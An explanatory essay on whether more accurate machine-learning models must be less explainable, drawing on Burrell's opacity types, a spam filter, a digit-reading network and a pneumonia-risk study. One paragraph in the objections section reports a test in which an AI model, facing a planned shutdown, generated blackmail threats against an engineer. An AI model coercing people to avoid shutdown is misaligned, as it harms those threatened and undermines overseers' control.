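# The accuracy-explainability trade-off in AI and Burrell's black-box problem

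## The trade-off claim and the terms needed to test it

The accuracy-explainability trade-off is the claim, common in machine learning, that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand, so choosing a model people can understand means accepting more errors. The claim matters most when a prediction affects someone, such as a patient given a risk score or an applicant turned down by a bank. Many writers take it for granted. For example, *Machine learning techniques for lipid nanoparticle formulation*, an article about designing drug carriers, describes linear regression as the simplest and most interpretable method, with a simplicity that comes "at the cost of predictive accuracy". But according to *Improving Explanations* (2026), the literature remains divided. Some researchers expect simpler models to predict worse, while others accept the trade-off in theory but think it seldom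 appears in practice, largely because there is no objective measure of interpretability.

The dispute stems from the problem of opacity, which is the inability to tell how or why a system reached its output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three forms of it: secrecy (deliberate concealment), technical illiteracy (code that only specialists can read) and opacity of scale (a mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human reasoning). Only opacity of scale has an obvious connection with accuracy. For example, a company can keep a simple formula secret, and publishing it would not make its predictions less accurate.

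### How a classifier learns

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given certain parameters. Training is the procedure that sets those parameters. A classifier is a model whose prediction is a category. *Disciplining Deliberation*, by the philosopher Sina Fazelpour (2024), gives an example from content moderation, in which a platform wants to know whether a post contains offensive language.

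Suppose the platform has ten thousand old posts that human moderators have marked as offensive or acceptable. Those marks are the labels. Developers describe each post by its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of insults in it and the number of earlier complaints against the account. A simple model gives each feature a weight, a number that fixes how much the feature counts. With invented weights, the model might compute

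score = −3 + 2 × (insults) + 1 × (complaints)

and then squeeze the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A post with one insult, from an account with two complaints, scores 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that it is offensive.

The learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with the labels, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the errors. It then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps until the loss stops falling.

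A sufficiently flexible model can bring its loss close to zero by memorising the examples, including their accidental features, and then do badly on new posts. Developers therefore split the labelled examples into training data, which the algorithm uses, and test data, which they withhold from it. Grote and Buchholz note in *Shaking up the dogma* that accuracy in the trade-off debate normally means accuracy on data that the model was not trained on.

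### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is easy to understand but can badly mislead when one outcome is rare. Google's teaching material for developers gives the example of a model that classifies 100 tumours, of which 91 are benign and 9 malignant. The model correctly identifies 90 of the benign tumours and 1 of the malignant ones, so its accuracy is 91% even though it misses eight of the nine cancers. A model that labels every tumour benign would also be 91% accurate.

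AUC, short for area under the curve, avoids this problem because it measures ranking. It is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two spam emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate emails score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one spam and one legitimate email, the spam email scores higher in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the cutoff above which emails go to the spam folder. A cutoff of 0.5 puts three of the five emails in the right place, and a cutoff of 0.3 puts four.

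An AUC of 1 is perfect and, as Google's *Classification* explains, 0.5 is what random guessing achieves. The model that calls every tumour benign gives all of them the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 when ties count as half. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists by Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), warns that AUC can look misleadingly high when a disease is rare, and that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning. A gap of 0.02 between two models is hard to judge until someone works out how many patients it affects.

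### Five recurring models

Logistic regression is the weighted sum described above. People usually call it interpretable because each feature's weight shows its effect on the score. For example, one more insult adds 2 to the score, regardless of the post's other features.

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as whether a post contains an insult and, if so, whether the account has more than one complaint. The answers lead to a prediction at the end of a branch. A small tree also counts as interpretable because anyone can retrace the path for a given post.

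Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the examples and a random subset of the features, then takes a vote. Boosted trees grow in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. Both methods pick up combinations of features that a single small tree misses. They usually count as black boxes because no single tree explains the result, and a reader who can follow one tree cannot keep track of five hundred.

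A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar points out that one prediction can involve millions of multiplications, far more than a person could follow. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that networks are also hard to follow because their features can interact in non-linear ways and they spread information across many units, whereas a decision tree has one readable test at each fork.

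These labels fit typical members of each family, but there are exceptions. Molnar observes that if developers limit every boosted tree to a single question, the result resembles a generalized additive model, which adds up one separately learned curve per input, so each input's effect can be graphed. A regression with hundreds of features is readable only in parts, and a tree can grow too large for anyone to follow as a whole. Attempts to measure interpretability have also produced odd results. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) mentions one set of criteria that ranked decision trees low. A researcher who classes every tree as interpretable and every ensemble as a black box has therefore assumed part of the answer before testing the trade-off claim.

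"Black box" can also mean a model whose workings are hidden because it is proprietary. In this sense, even a short formula is a black box to the people it is used to judge.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model has a restricted form, chosen so that a person can follow how it computes its output. A post hoc explanation describes a model after it has been trained and does not change its predictions. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the model incorrectly.

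Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision. For the post with one insult and two complaints, one local explanation is that the insult added 2 and the complaints together added 2 to a starting value of −3. Another is that the probability would have been 0.27 without the insult. Anyone who can rerun the model can produce a true statement of this second kind, even for a neural network, but it may not hold for the next post. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all posts. In logistic regression, the same short formula provides both local and global explanations, whereas a global explanation of a neural network is much harder to get.

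A common approach is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex model's predictions. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate, or any other explanation, matches what the original model does. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, point out that a surrogate too simple to match the model across all inputs cannot reliably explain the model's general behaviour. Some methods therefore fit a surrogate only to inputs similar to one case, but a user then needs many surrogates to understand how the model behaves in general.

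High fidelity does not make a surrogate a good predictor. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions capture. The network reached 0.87. A linear surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78.

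This affects how to measure the accuracy loss, which is how much predictive performance drops when the best interpretable model replaces the best model of any kind. In Eshbaugh's example, the gap between the network and the plain linear model is 0.09. Mistaking the surrogate for the best interpretable model would put the loss at 0.20. Even 0.09 may be too high, since another interpretable model might outperform the linear one.

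"Explainability" is also used in different ways. Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, reserve it for the link between a model and existing scientific knowledge, and use "interpretability" for the model's structure. Crook and colleagues leave open whether the two words differ in meaning. For decisions about people, the most useful definition is how well a particular person can understand and anticipate a model's outputs, by whatever means. Under this definition, the same model may be much more explainable to a statistician than to a loan applicant.

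### Three readings of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from running together a claim about mathematics, a claim about datasets and a claim about decisions.

If the trade-off is a mathematical necessity, a gain in performance must bring a loss of explainability. Crook and colleagues formulate it this way, though only for "some real-world tasks". This version needs a proof, and Grote and Buchholz know of none. They contrast it with algorithmic fairness, where a theorem shows that certain statistical measures conflict. A similar theorem here would need an exact definition of interpretability, but the concept is vague and varies with context. Logic does support a weaker claim. As Fazelpour notes, the best model in a restricted class can at most match the best in the wider class, and accuracy is lost only if no interpretable model is among the most accurate. A single interpretable model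 that matches the best model on a task would therefore refute the trade-off for that task. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the search may have missed it.

The claim can also describe a regularity, namely that on most real datasets the most accurate model is a black box. Testing this requires comparing both kinds of model across many datasets, with equal effort spent on each. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, summarise one such comparison, by Johansson and colleagues, on 16 drug-research tasks. On average, random forests beat the best transparent method by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. Garouani and colleagues call the gap modest, which is fair for accuracy, but an AUC difference close to 0.1 would be a fifth of the distance from guessing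 (0.5) to perfection (1).

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, denies that the regularity holds for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. This contradicts the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 view that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Outcomes are noisy when two cases with identical features can turn out differently, as two borrowers with the same file can. Images lack this noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate there. If Rudin is right, an average over all datasets means little, because it would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researcher included.

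Finally, the trade-off can be a choice that someone faces when picking a model. Grote and Buchholz count this as a genuine trade-off only if the two aims conflict and the choice between them is hard, with each option better than the other in some relevant respect. They think AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fails the second condition because its users want accurate structures above all, so they have good reason to take the most accurate model and little difficulty deciding.

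Crook and colleagues argue that a team with more time may improve both accuracy and explainability, and that a fair comparison gives both approaches the same resources. Computing needs can be large. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a method that searches for very compact decision trees needed up to a hundred times as much computing time as ordinary trees.

The benefits of a readable model can also offset any loss of accuracy. When Rudin's team set out in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could discuss the logistic model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions overall. Wanting explanations doesn't always restrict the choice of model, either. Fazelpour points out that many post hoc methods work on any model and so involve no loss of accuracy,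 though doubts remain about whether their explanations are reliable. The evidence relevant to choosing a model is therefore specific to each case: the consequences of each kind of error, the time available, the legal requirements, and what users actually do with the model.

### What to ask of each case

Whether the trade-off applies to a particular system depends on why the system is opaque. If the obstacle is secrecy, disclosure removes it without affecting accuracy. If the obstacle is technical illiteracy, training or a plain-language account may be enough. It makes sense to ask how much accuracy would be lost with a simpler model only if the obstacle is scale.

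To establish that loss of accuracy, researchers need to train an interpretable model directly on the same data, with real effort, and score it against the black-box model on the same test cases by the same measure.

The remaining questions are whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether its audience understands it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, stresses that faithfulness and plausibility to humans need not go together, and that researchers should test them separately. Someone whose post was deleted may readily believe that an insult was the reason, even if the network reacted to something else. A printout of all the network's weights would be entirely faithful but useless to that person. Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish its faithfulness either, because, as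 Dembinsky and colleagues note, people who see a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty.

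## Burrell's three kinds of opacity: the digit reader and the spam filter

Burrell's 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, is about systems that classify and rank people and messages, such as spam filters, fraud detectors, search engines and credit scores. People affected by these systems rarely know how the inputs led to the result, and sometimes do not know what the inputs were. Burrell drew on the computer science literature and companies' public accounts of their practices, and also ran and altered some machine-learning code herself. She separated the causes of opacity because a remedy for one may do nothing about another, as when code is published but the people affected cannot read it.

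### Secrecy

A company may hide how its classifier works to stop competitors from copying it or to stop the people it classifies from gaming it. Burrell also discusses a more suspicious account by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that secrecy also lets firms evade regulation, manipulate customers and discriminate without anyone noticing.

Pasquale describes several ways of keeping outsiders ignorant. Real secrecy uses a barrier, such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people to keep information private, as when bank staff may not reveal a customer's balance. Obfuscation hides information in a mass of other material, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale uses "opacity" to mean incomprehensibility that someone could remedy, so for him the main obstacles are law and power.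 Burrell's typology allows for a kind of incomprehensibility that no change in the law would remedy.

The obvious remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which regulators can compel if firms refuse. SCL's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity*, an article for technology lawyers that builds on Burrell, describes secrecy as the easy case in principle, which can be addressed by removing the legal protections, creating rights to information and encouraging open-source systems.

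This remedy suits spam filters poorly, because disclosure can make their predictions worse. A spammer who knows which words count against a message will leave them out, and the filter will then miss more spam. Pasquale accepts that disclosure could make some systems ineffective, and suggests that a trusted, independent auditor inspect them on the public's behalf and keep the details confidential. Such an auditor could also inspect proprietary scores like those some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

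Both remedies assume that whoever reads the code will find what is wrong with it. This is plausible for a short formula that a person wrote, but the code behind a learned model may be a standard learning algorithm with nothing objectionable in it, and any fault then lies in the data or in the weights the algorithm produced. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a broader version of this point in *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They object to the assumption that someone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it.

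### Technical illiteracy

Reading and writing code are specialist skills. The central step of a simple spam filter fits on one line of code, which multiplies a list of word indicators by a list of weights, adds a constant and checks whether the result is above zero. A programmer can read that line in seconds, but most people whose email the filter sorts cannot.

The remedy Burrell discusses is education, for the general public and for people who investigate algorithms professionally, such as journalists. It helps that programmers learn to write for human readers as well as machines, so anyone with the right training can understand well-written code. But learning to program takes too long to help someone whose loan application has just been rejected. A specialist who understands the system and can explain it in ordinary language would be more useful to that person.

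### Opacity of scale

Opacity of scale would remain even if every company published its code and every citizen could program. Burrell distinguishes it from the difficulty of large software projects, where many teams write separate components and no engineer knows the whole. A machine-learning program can be short and clear, and its data extensive but comprehensible, yet the way they interact can be hard to understand. The learning algorithm adjusts thousands of weights at once to reduce the loss, whereas a person thinks about the same problem using a few named concepts. The weights need not correspond to any of those concepts, so they can be opaque to developers as well as the public.

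Burrell considers a few responses to opacity. Developers can simplify the model, for example by reducing the number of features. Institutions can decline to use machine learning for certain important decisions, as credit scorers did by her account. Researchers can also test a system without trying to understand its internal workings. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matching financial records apply for a loan, and a model approves 700 of the men and 500 of the women. The gap is strong evidence of discrimination whatever the weights are. But the test does not show which inputs caused the gap, and it can find only the kinds of unfairness the tester looked for.

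### The digit reader

Burrell's first worked example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes images of 8 by 8 pixels and has a hidden layer of 25 nodes and an output layer of 10 nodes, one for each digit. Connecting every pixel to every hidden node takes 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights, and connecting every hidden node to every output node takes another 25 × 10 = 250. The total is 1,850 weights, or 1,885 parameters if each of the 35 nodes also has an adjustable constant, as is usual.

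Each hidden node converts its weighted sum of the 64 pixel values into a number between 0 and 1, and each output node does the same with the 25 numbers from the hidden layer. The network reads the image as the digit whose output node has the highest value. Someone with a pencil, taking five seconds per multiplication, could do all this in about two and a half hours. They would get the same answer as the network but still be unable to say why the image was read as a 3 rather than an 8.

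The example comes from an online course by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which uses a larger network than the one Burrell describes. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), a write-up of the exercise, gives images of 20 by 20 pixels and the same 25 hidden nodes, which makes 10,285 weights including the constants. The difference does not affect Burrell's argument, since nobody can make sense of even the 1,850 weights in Burrell's version by reading through them.

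Burrell displayed each hidden node's weights as a small picture and found that the nodes did not divide up the work by stroke, with one node for bars and another for loops. A person writing rules for recognising digits, by contrast, would probably start with strokes, since a 7 has a horizontal bar and a slanted line, and an 8 has two closed loops.

The training procedure explains why. The loss depends only on the ten outputs, so training does not reward a node for detecting a shape that people have a name for. Suppose that one node responds to "half a loop plus a bar" and another to "half a loop minus a bar". Ignoring the squeezing step, the output layer can add the two together and recover a whole loop:

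(½ loop + bar) + (½ loop − bar) = loop

A network with these two nodes can recognise an 8 as well as a network with a dedicated loop detector. Mixed arrangements far outnumber tidy ones, so there is no particular reason for training to end at a tidy one.

How unreadable the hidden nodes are is debatable, because *Neural Networks Learning* interprets its own pictures differently, describing the nodes as rough detectors of strokes and other patterns. Both judgements rest on looking at pictures of weights, which is weak evidence because people easily see shapes in noise and miss patterns they do not expect. A better test would be to find the images that activate each node most strongly and ask several people independently what those images have in common. Burrell's example supports the claim that the nodes do not match the strokes a person would have chosen, but it does not establish that they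 have no describable function.

Training the network a second time on the same images produces different weights because the algorithm starts with random numbers, between −0.12 and 0.12 in the course exercise. The randomness is necessary because if all 25 hidden nodes started with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections at every step and remain copies of one another. According to the write-up, accuracy on the training images varies by about one percentage point between runs.

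Networks that behave identically can still differ inside. Swapping two hidden nodes, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, and 25 nodes can be arranged in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders. "The seventh node detects curves" is therefore at most a fact about one trained network, and someone who had carefully studied that network would have to start again after the next training run. A later section discusses how the existence of many equally good models affects the trade-off.

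### The spam filter

The second example comes from *Programming Exercise 6*, a handout for the same course, in which students build a spam filter from a public collection of emails. To standardise the text, a program converts it to lower case, replaces each web address with "httpaddr" and each number with "number", and cuts words to their stems, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount". The vocabulary consists of the 1,899 stems that occur at least 100 times in the collection. Each email then becomes a list of 1,899 zeros and ones, where a one means that the email contains the corresponding stem.

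The classifier is a linear support vector machine. Like logistic regression, it computes a weighted sum, but training sets the weights so that the boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for training examples that end up on the wrong side. It labels an email as spam if the sum plus a constant called the intercept is above zero, and unlike logistic regression, it doesn't produce a probability.

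In the filter that Burrell examined, "our" has a weight of 0.500810, "click" has 0.464474 and "Nigeria" has −0.001861. Take an invented message that reads "Click our Nigeria". Its words add up to

0.464474 + 0.500810 − 0.001861 = 0.963423

The message looks like spam, but the sum alone is not enough to classify it, because Burrell's article does not give the intercept, which the software learns along with the weights. With an intercept of −0.5, the filter would classify the message as spam, but with −1.2 it would send it to the inbox. Repeating "click" ten times would make no difference, because the filter records only whether a word occurs.

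The weight for "Nigeria" is surprising. Many people would recognise the scam in which a stranger asks for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, and would see the country's name as a clue. In this model, the word counts very slightly against an email being spam, and its effect is about 270 times smaller than that of "our". The name may still be related to fraud in the training emails, because a weight reflects what a word adds once the model has taken the other words into account. If scam emails that mention Nigeria also contain "dollar" and "please", the name may add little to what those words already indicate. A person reading the list of weights could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single entry.

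Burrell also tried removing the references to money and the word "please" from a scam email of this type. The handout lists the stems of "dollar" and "please" among the strongest signs of spam, so these edits make the filter less likely to classify the message as spam. A human reader would still recognise the scam. Burrell explains that people recognise spam by genre. They identify a message as a Nigerian scam, a phishing attempt or a sales pitch for pills, and they have some idea of what the sender wants. The filter only computes a sum over the words, regardless of their order, and has no representation of senders or their motives.

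Even so, the spam filter is much easier to inspect than the digit reader. The handout's sample email contains only 45 of the 1,899 vocabulary words, so a complete account of its score has 45 weights and the intercept. Anyone could sort that list and read the top five. Anyone reading the filter's overall list of top words can also discover that it has partly learned to recognise messages in web-page format. One of the 15 strongest signs of spam is "nbsp", the code for a blank space in web pages. The standardising program removes formatting tags, but this code is not a tag, so it stays in the text.

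### How much complexity is unavoidable?

Burrell accepts that a learned model can be simple enough to understand almost completely, but she doubts that such a model would be very useful. She writes that useful models have "a degree of unavoidable complexity". This is a version of the trade-off claim, but her two examples do not test it. Both are teaching exercises, and the article does not compare the accuracy of either with that of a simpler model.

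*Programming Exercise 3*, from the course materials, provides part of a comparison for the digit reader. Students classify 5,000 digit images with ten logistic regressions, one for each digit, and then with a network that has 25 hidden nodes. The regressions classify 95.1% of the images correctly, with about 245 errors, and the network 97.5%, with about 125. The regressions are hardly simple, since they have 4,010 weights in total, but each set of weights belongs to a single digit.

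These percentages are for the training images, however, not for withheld test data. *Neural Networks Learning* describes a network of the same size that scored 94.8% after 40 rounds of training and 100% after 200 rounds without the usual penalty on large weights. Depending on the settings, the network can score slightly below the regressions or well above them, though the perfect score may largely reflect memorisation.

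3Blue1Brown, a website that teaches mathematics through animation, reports that its network, with two hidden layers of 16 nodes each, correctly classifies about 96% of new images. Adjusting the hidden layers raises this to about 98%, and modern networks with more sophisticated designs reach 99.75%. Out of 10,000 digits, errors fall from about 400 to 25, a difference that would matter a great deal to a post office. Added complexity clearly improves accuracy here, which fits Rudin's view that complex networks have the advantage on images. But even the smallest of these networks is a black box, so the figures only compare black boxes of differing complexity, and how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose remains unknown.

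If complexity means the type of model, the spam filter is better evidence against Burrell's claim than for it. A linear model, a type people usually call interpretable, classified 98.5% of 1,000 test emails correctly. If complexity means size, the exercise doesn't settle the question. The handout notes that real filters often use 10,000 to 50,000 words, but it doesn't give the accuracy gained from the extra words or lost by using only 50. A simple test would be to train the same kind of model on 50, 200, 1,899 and 20,000 words and score each version on the same test emails. If accuracy stopped improving at 200 words, most of the complexity would be unnecessary. Burrell may still be right about spam in particular, because a short list of suspicious words is easy to evade. A 50-word filter that did well on last year's emails might fail quickly against spammers who adapt.

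Another exercise in the handout shows that a model's opacity depends on its size as well as its type. Before they reach the spam filter, students train a support vector machine on points that no straight line can separate. They use a Gaussian kernel, which classifies a new point by its similarity to training examples. The resulting model has no weight for each feature, so it is a black box by type. Because the points have only two features, however, a graph in the handout can show the model's whole boundary, and a student can see how it will classify any point. The spam filter has a more readable form, but no one could draw its boundary in 1,899 dimensions.

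### Later taxonomies

Philosophers have since divided opacity in other ways, mostly with scientific uses of computers in mind. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person might need to know about a system: the algorithm, its realisation in code, and how that code ran on particular hardware and data.

The two course exercises show how someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A person may know the spam filter's algorithm, which adds up word weights, without knowing the code well enough to notice that it leaves "nbsp" in the text. Knowing both would not explain why this morning's digit reader has different weights from yesterday's, because the difference comes from the random starting values of each run. Creel opposes the view that scientists should treat opaque systems as mere instruments and give up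 on understanding them. She recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency is most useful for the task, even if the others can't be achieved. Burrell's categories describe why people lack knowledge and Creel's describe what that knowledge is about, so the two can be used together. For instance, a company could publish its algorithm but keep its code secret.

Another distinction applies to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It is between how a network changes in response to data and what it has learned as a result. For the digit reader, a complete set of equations describes how the network changes, and students on the course program these equations themselves. Burrell could not tell what the network had learned by looking at the hidden nodes. Other models raise the same difficulty, including support vector machines with non-linear kernels and large combinations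 of models, so some philosophers seem to take too narrow a view when they treat it as special to deep networks.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list of causes to eight, grouped under the system's architecture, its analysis, and the social and technical setting in which people use it. Like Burrell, they argue that the right remedy depends on the source of the opacity. A longer list may help an engineer who has to work out why a particular system is opaque.

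Duede (2022) questions how much opacity matters in science. He thinks philosophers are pessimistic about opaque models because they overlook how scientists use them. A network may suggest a hypothesis (what philosophers call the context of discovery), which researchers can then test by other means (the context of justification). If a network identifies a promising drug and a laboratory trial confirms that it works, how the network selected it matters less. This argument does not transfer easily to Burrell's cases. When a filter deletes a message or a bank rejects an applicant, the decision usually follows the model's output without an independent check.

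### Objections to the black-box picture

There is also a dispute over whether opacity is a property of the technology or of the organisations that use it. In *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the technology. They regard opacity as a structural feature of complex models rather than a failure of disclosure, and argue that people can fail to reach a stable understanding of even a fully specified, deterministic system. The digit reader is a small-scale example. Once trained, it always produces the same output for the same image, and anyone can inspect all of its weights.

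Critics of the black-box picture reply that it makes AI systems seem more mysterious than they are, which benefits the companies that sell them. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) cites a test in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional firm. Anthropic supplied emails from an engineer who planned to shut the system down. The emails also implied that the engineer was having an affair. The model generated blackmail threats, and news outlets reported this dramatically, reminding readers that the inner workings of such systems are unknown. Salvaggio considers the threats an inevitable result of the prompt.

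The two positions are partly about different questions. The prompt may explain why blackmail was a likely output without explaining which computations in the network produced it. For some purposes the first kind of explanation is enough, because people can learn a good deal about any system from its purpose, inputs and results. A bank that uses an unreadable model still chose the training data and the approval cutoff and decided that the model was fit for the job, and it can answer for those choices without interpreting the model's weights. But an applicant who asks which part of their file led to the rejection needs an explanation of the model's own calculation. For the spam filter, this can be a list of the words in a message and their weights. The digit reader has no comparable list, because each pixel affects the answer through all 25 hidden nodes.

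## Pneumonia risk: an accurate network passed over for a readable model

In the mid-1990s, a group of American doctors and computer scientists tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but the group judged it too risky to use on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe that decision and re-analyse some of the data with a newer kind of readable model.

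In Burrell's terms, the network was opaque only because of its scale. The researchers had built it themselves, so it was not secret from them, and the computer scientists among them could read the code. But they could not tell which patterns the network had learned.

### Deciding who can safely stay at home

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a small neural network with about 600 weights, and a program that learned if-then rules. The group used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

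*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how the rules worked. One program generated a large set of plausible rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose a subset of them, based partly on how serious each kind of mistake was. When rules disagreed about a patient, the prediction was decided by a vote that gave more weight to more reliable rules.

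The weight given to each kind of mistake greatly changed the results. When both kinds counted equally, the chosen rules classed 98.9% of the test patients as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Their accuracy was 89.9%, barely better than predicting that everyone would survive. When wrongly classing a patient as low risk counted 30 times as much as the opposite mistake, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the rules became far more useful. Of the 1,521 patients they classed as low risk, 15 died, a death rate of 1%, which is about what the doctors on the project were willing to accept.

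The eight models in the 1997 study performed similarly at identifying low-risk patients. For each model, the researchers selected the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, the death rate in that group was below 1.5% for every model. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models.

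### The asthma rule

One rule the program learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

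A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, and intensive care reduces this to 5%. The hospital records reflect only the 5% death rate. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is correct about the patients in the records, but if doctors use it to decide whom to send home, they will underestimate the risk to asthmatics by a factor of four.

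The network had learned from the same kind of data, so the team assumed it had picked up the same pattern. They knew they could retrain it without asthmatics, delete the asthma feature, or relabel the asthmatics in the training data as if they had died, but none of these repairs is ideal. Caruana warns that deleting the feature does not solve the problem, probably because other recorded features can stand in for it, such as wheezing, which is common in people with asthma.

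The team rejected the network because they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about, not because of asthma. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The rules could not show whether the network had learned any of these, because it was more accurate and might have found patterns that the rules had missed. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this just by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

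Later evidence suggests they were right to worry. When Caruana and colleagues re-analysed the hospital records, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The rule learner had not revealed these patterns. The network may well have learned them too, though nobody has shown that it did.

### The gap of 0.86 to 0.77

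Caruana and colleagues report that the network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset while logistic regression reached only 0.77, so the story is often told as a large sacrifice of accuracy. These figures come from different patients than the 14,199 hospital patients. They match the results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom were treated at home. The models also had a different task, predicting "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death.

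The winning model, with an AUC of 0.863, averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each. During training, these networks also learned to predict related facts, such as length of hospital stay, which helped them recognise serious illness. Logistic regression scored 0.774, but this probably understates what it could do, because it had scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients and did worse with 1,601. More data should not make a method worse, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting its 102 variables was to blame.

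The study also included a more accurate readable model than logistic regression, a set of 35 rules that used only 22 variables and scored 0.851. If the rules count as interpretable, the accuracy loss was 0.012 rather than 0.089, and the difference between the rules and the network was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the two were equally good, because only 79 of the 686 test patients had a dire outcome, and a test with so few cases could easily miss a real difference. Following how 35 rules with different weights combine also takes some effort, though far less than following 151,040 weights.

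### An additive model with pairs

For their re-analysis, Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of features. Its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability that the patient dies, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

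A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and all the other terms are zero, the patient's total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which converts to a risk of about 30%. Anyone with the graphs could do this calculation and see that the fever contributed more than age.

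Statisticians originally fitted such curves with splines, which are smooth by design. Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees instead, a method now known as the explainable boosting machine. All the curves start flat. The algorithm grows a very small decision tree that uses only the first feature to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds the tree's output to that feature's curve, then does the same for the next feature, cycling through all of them repeatedly. Training stops when predictions on withheld data no longer improve (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*). By then the model may contain thousands of trees, but each uses a single feature, so all the trees for age add up to one graph with many small steps.

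The researchers fitted the pneumonia model 100 times on random samples of the patients and averaged the results. The variation between the 100 versions showed how uncertain each part of a curve was.

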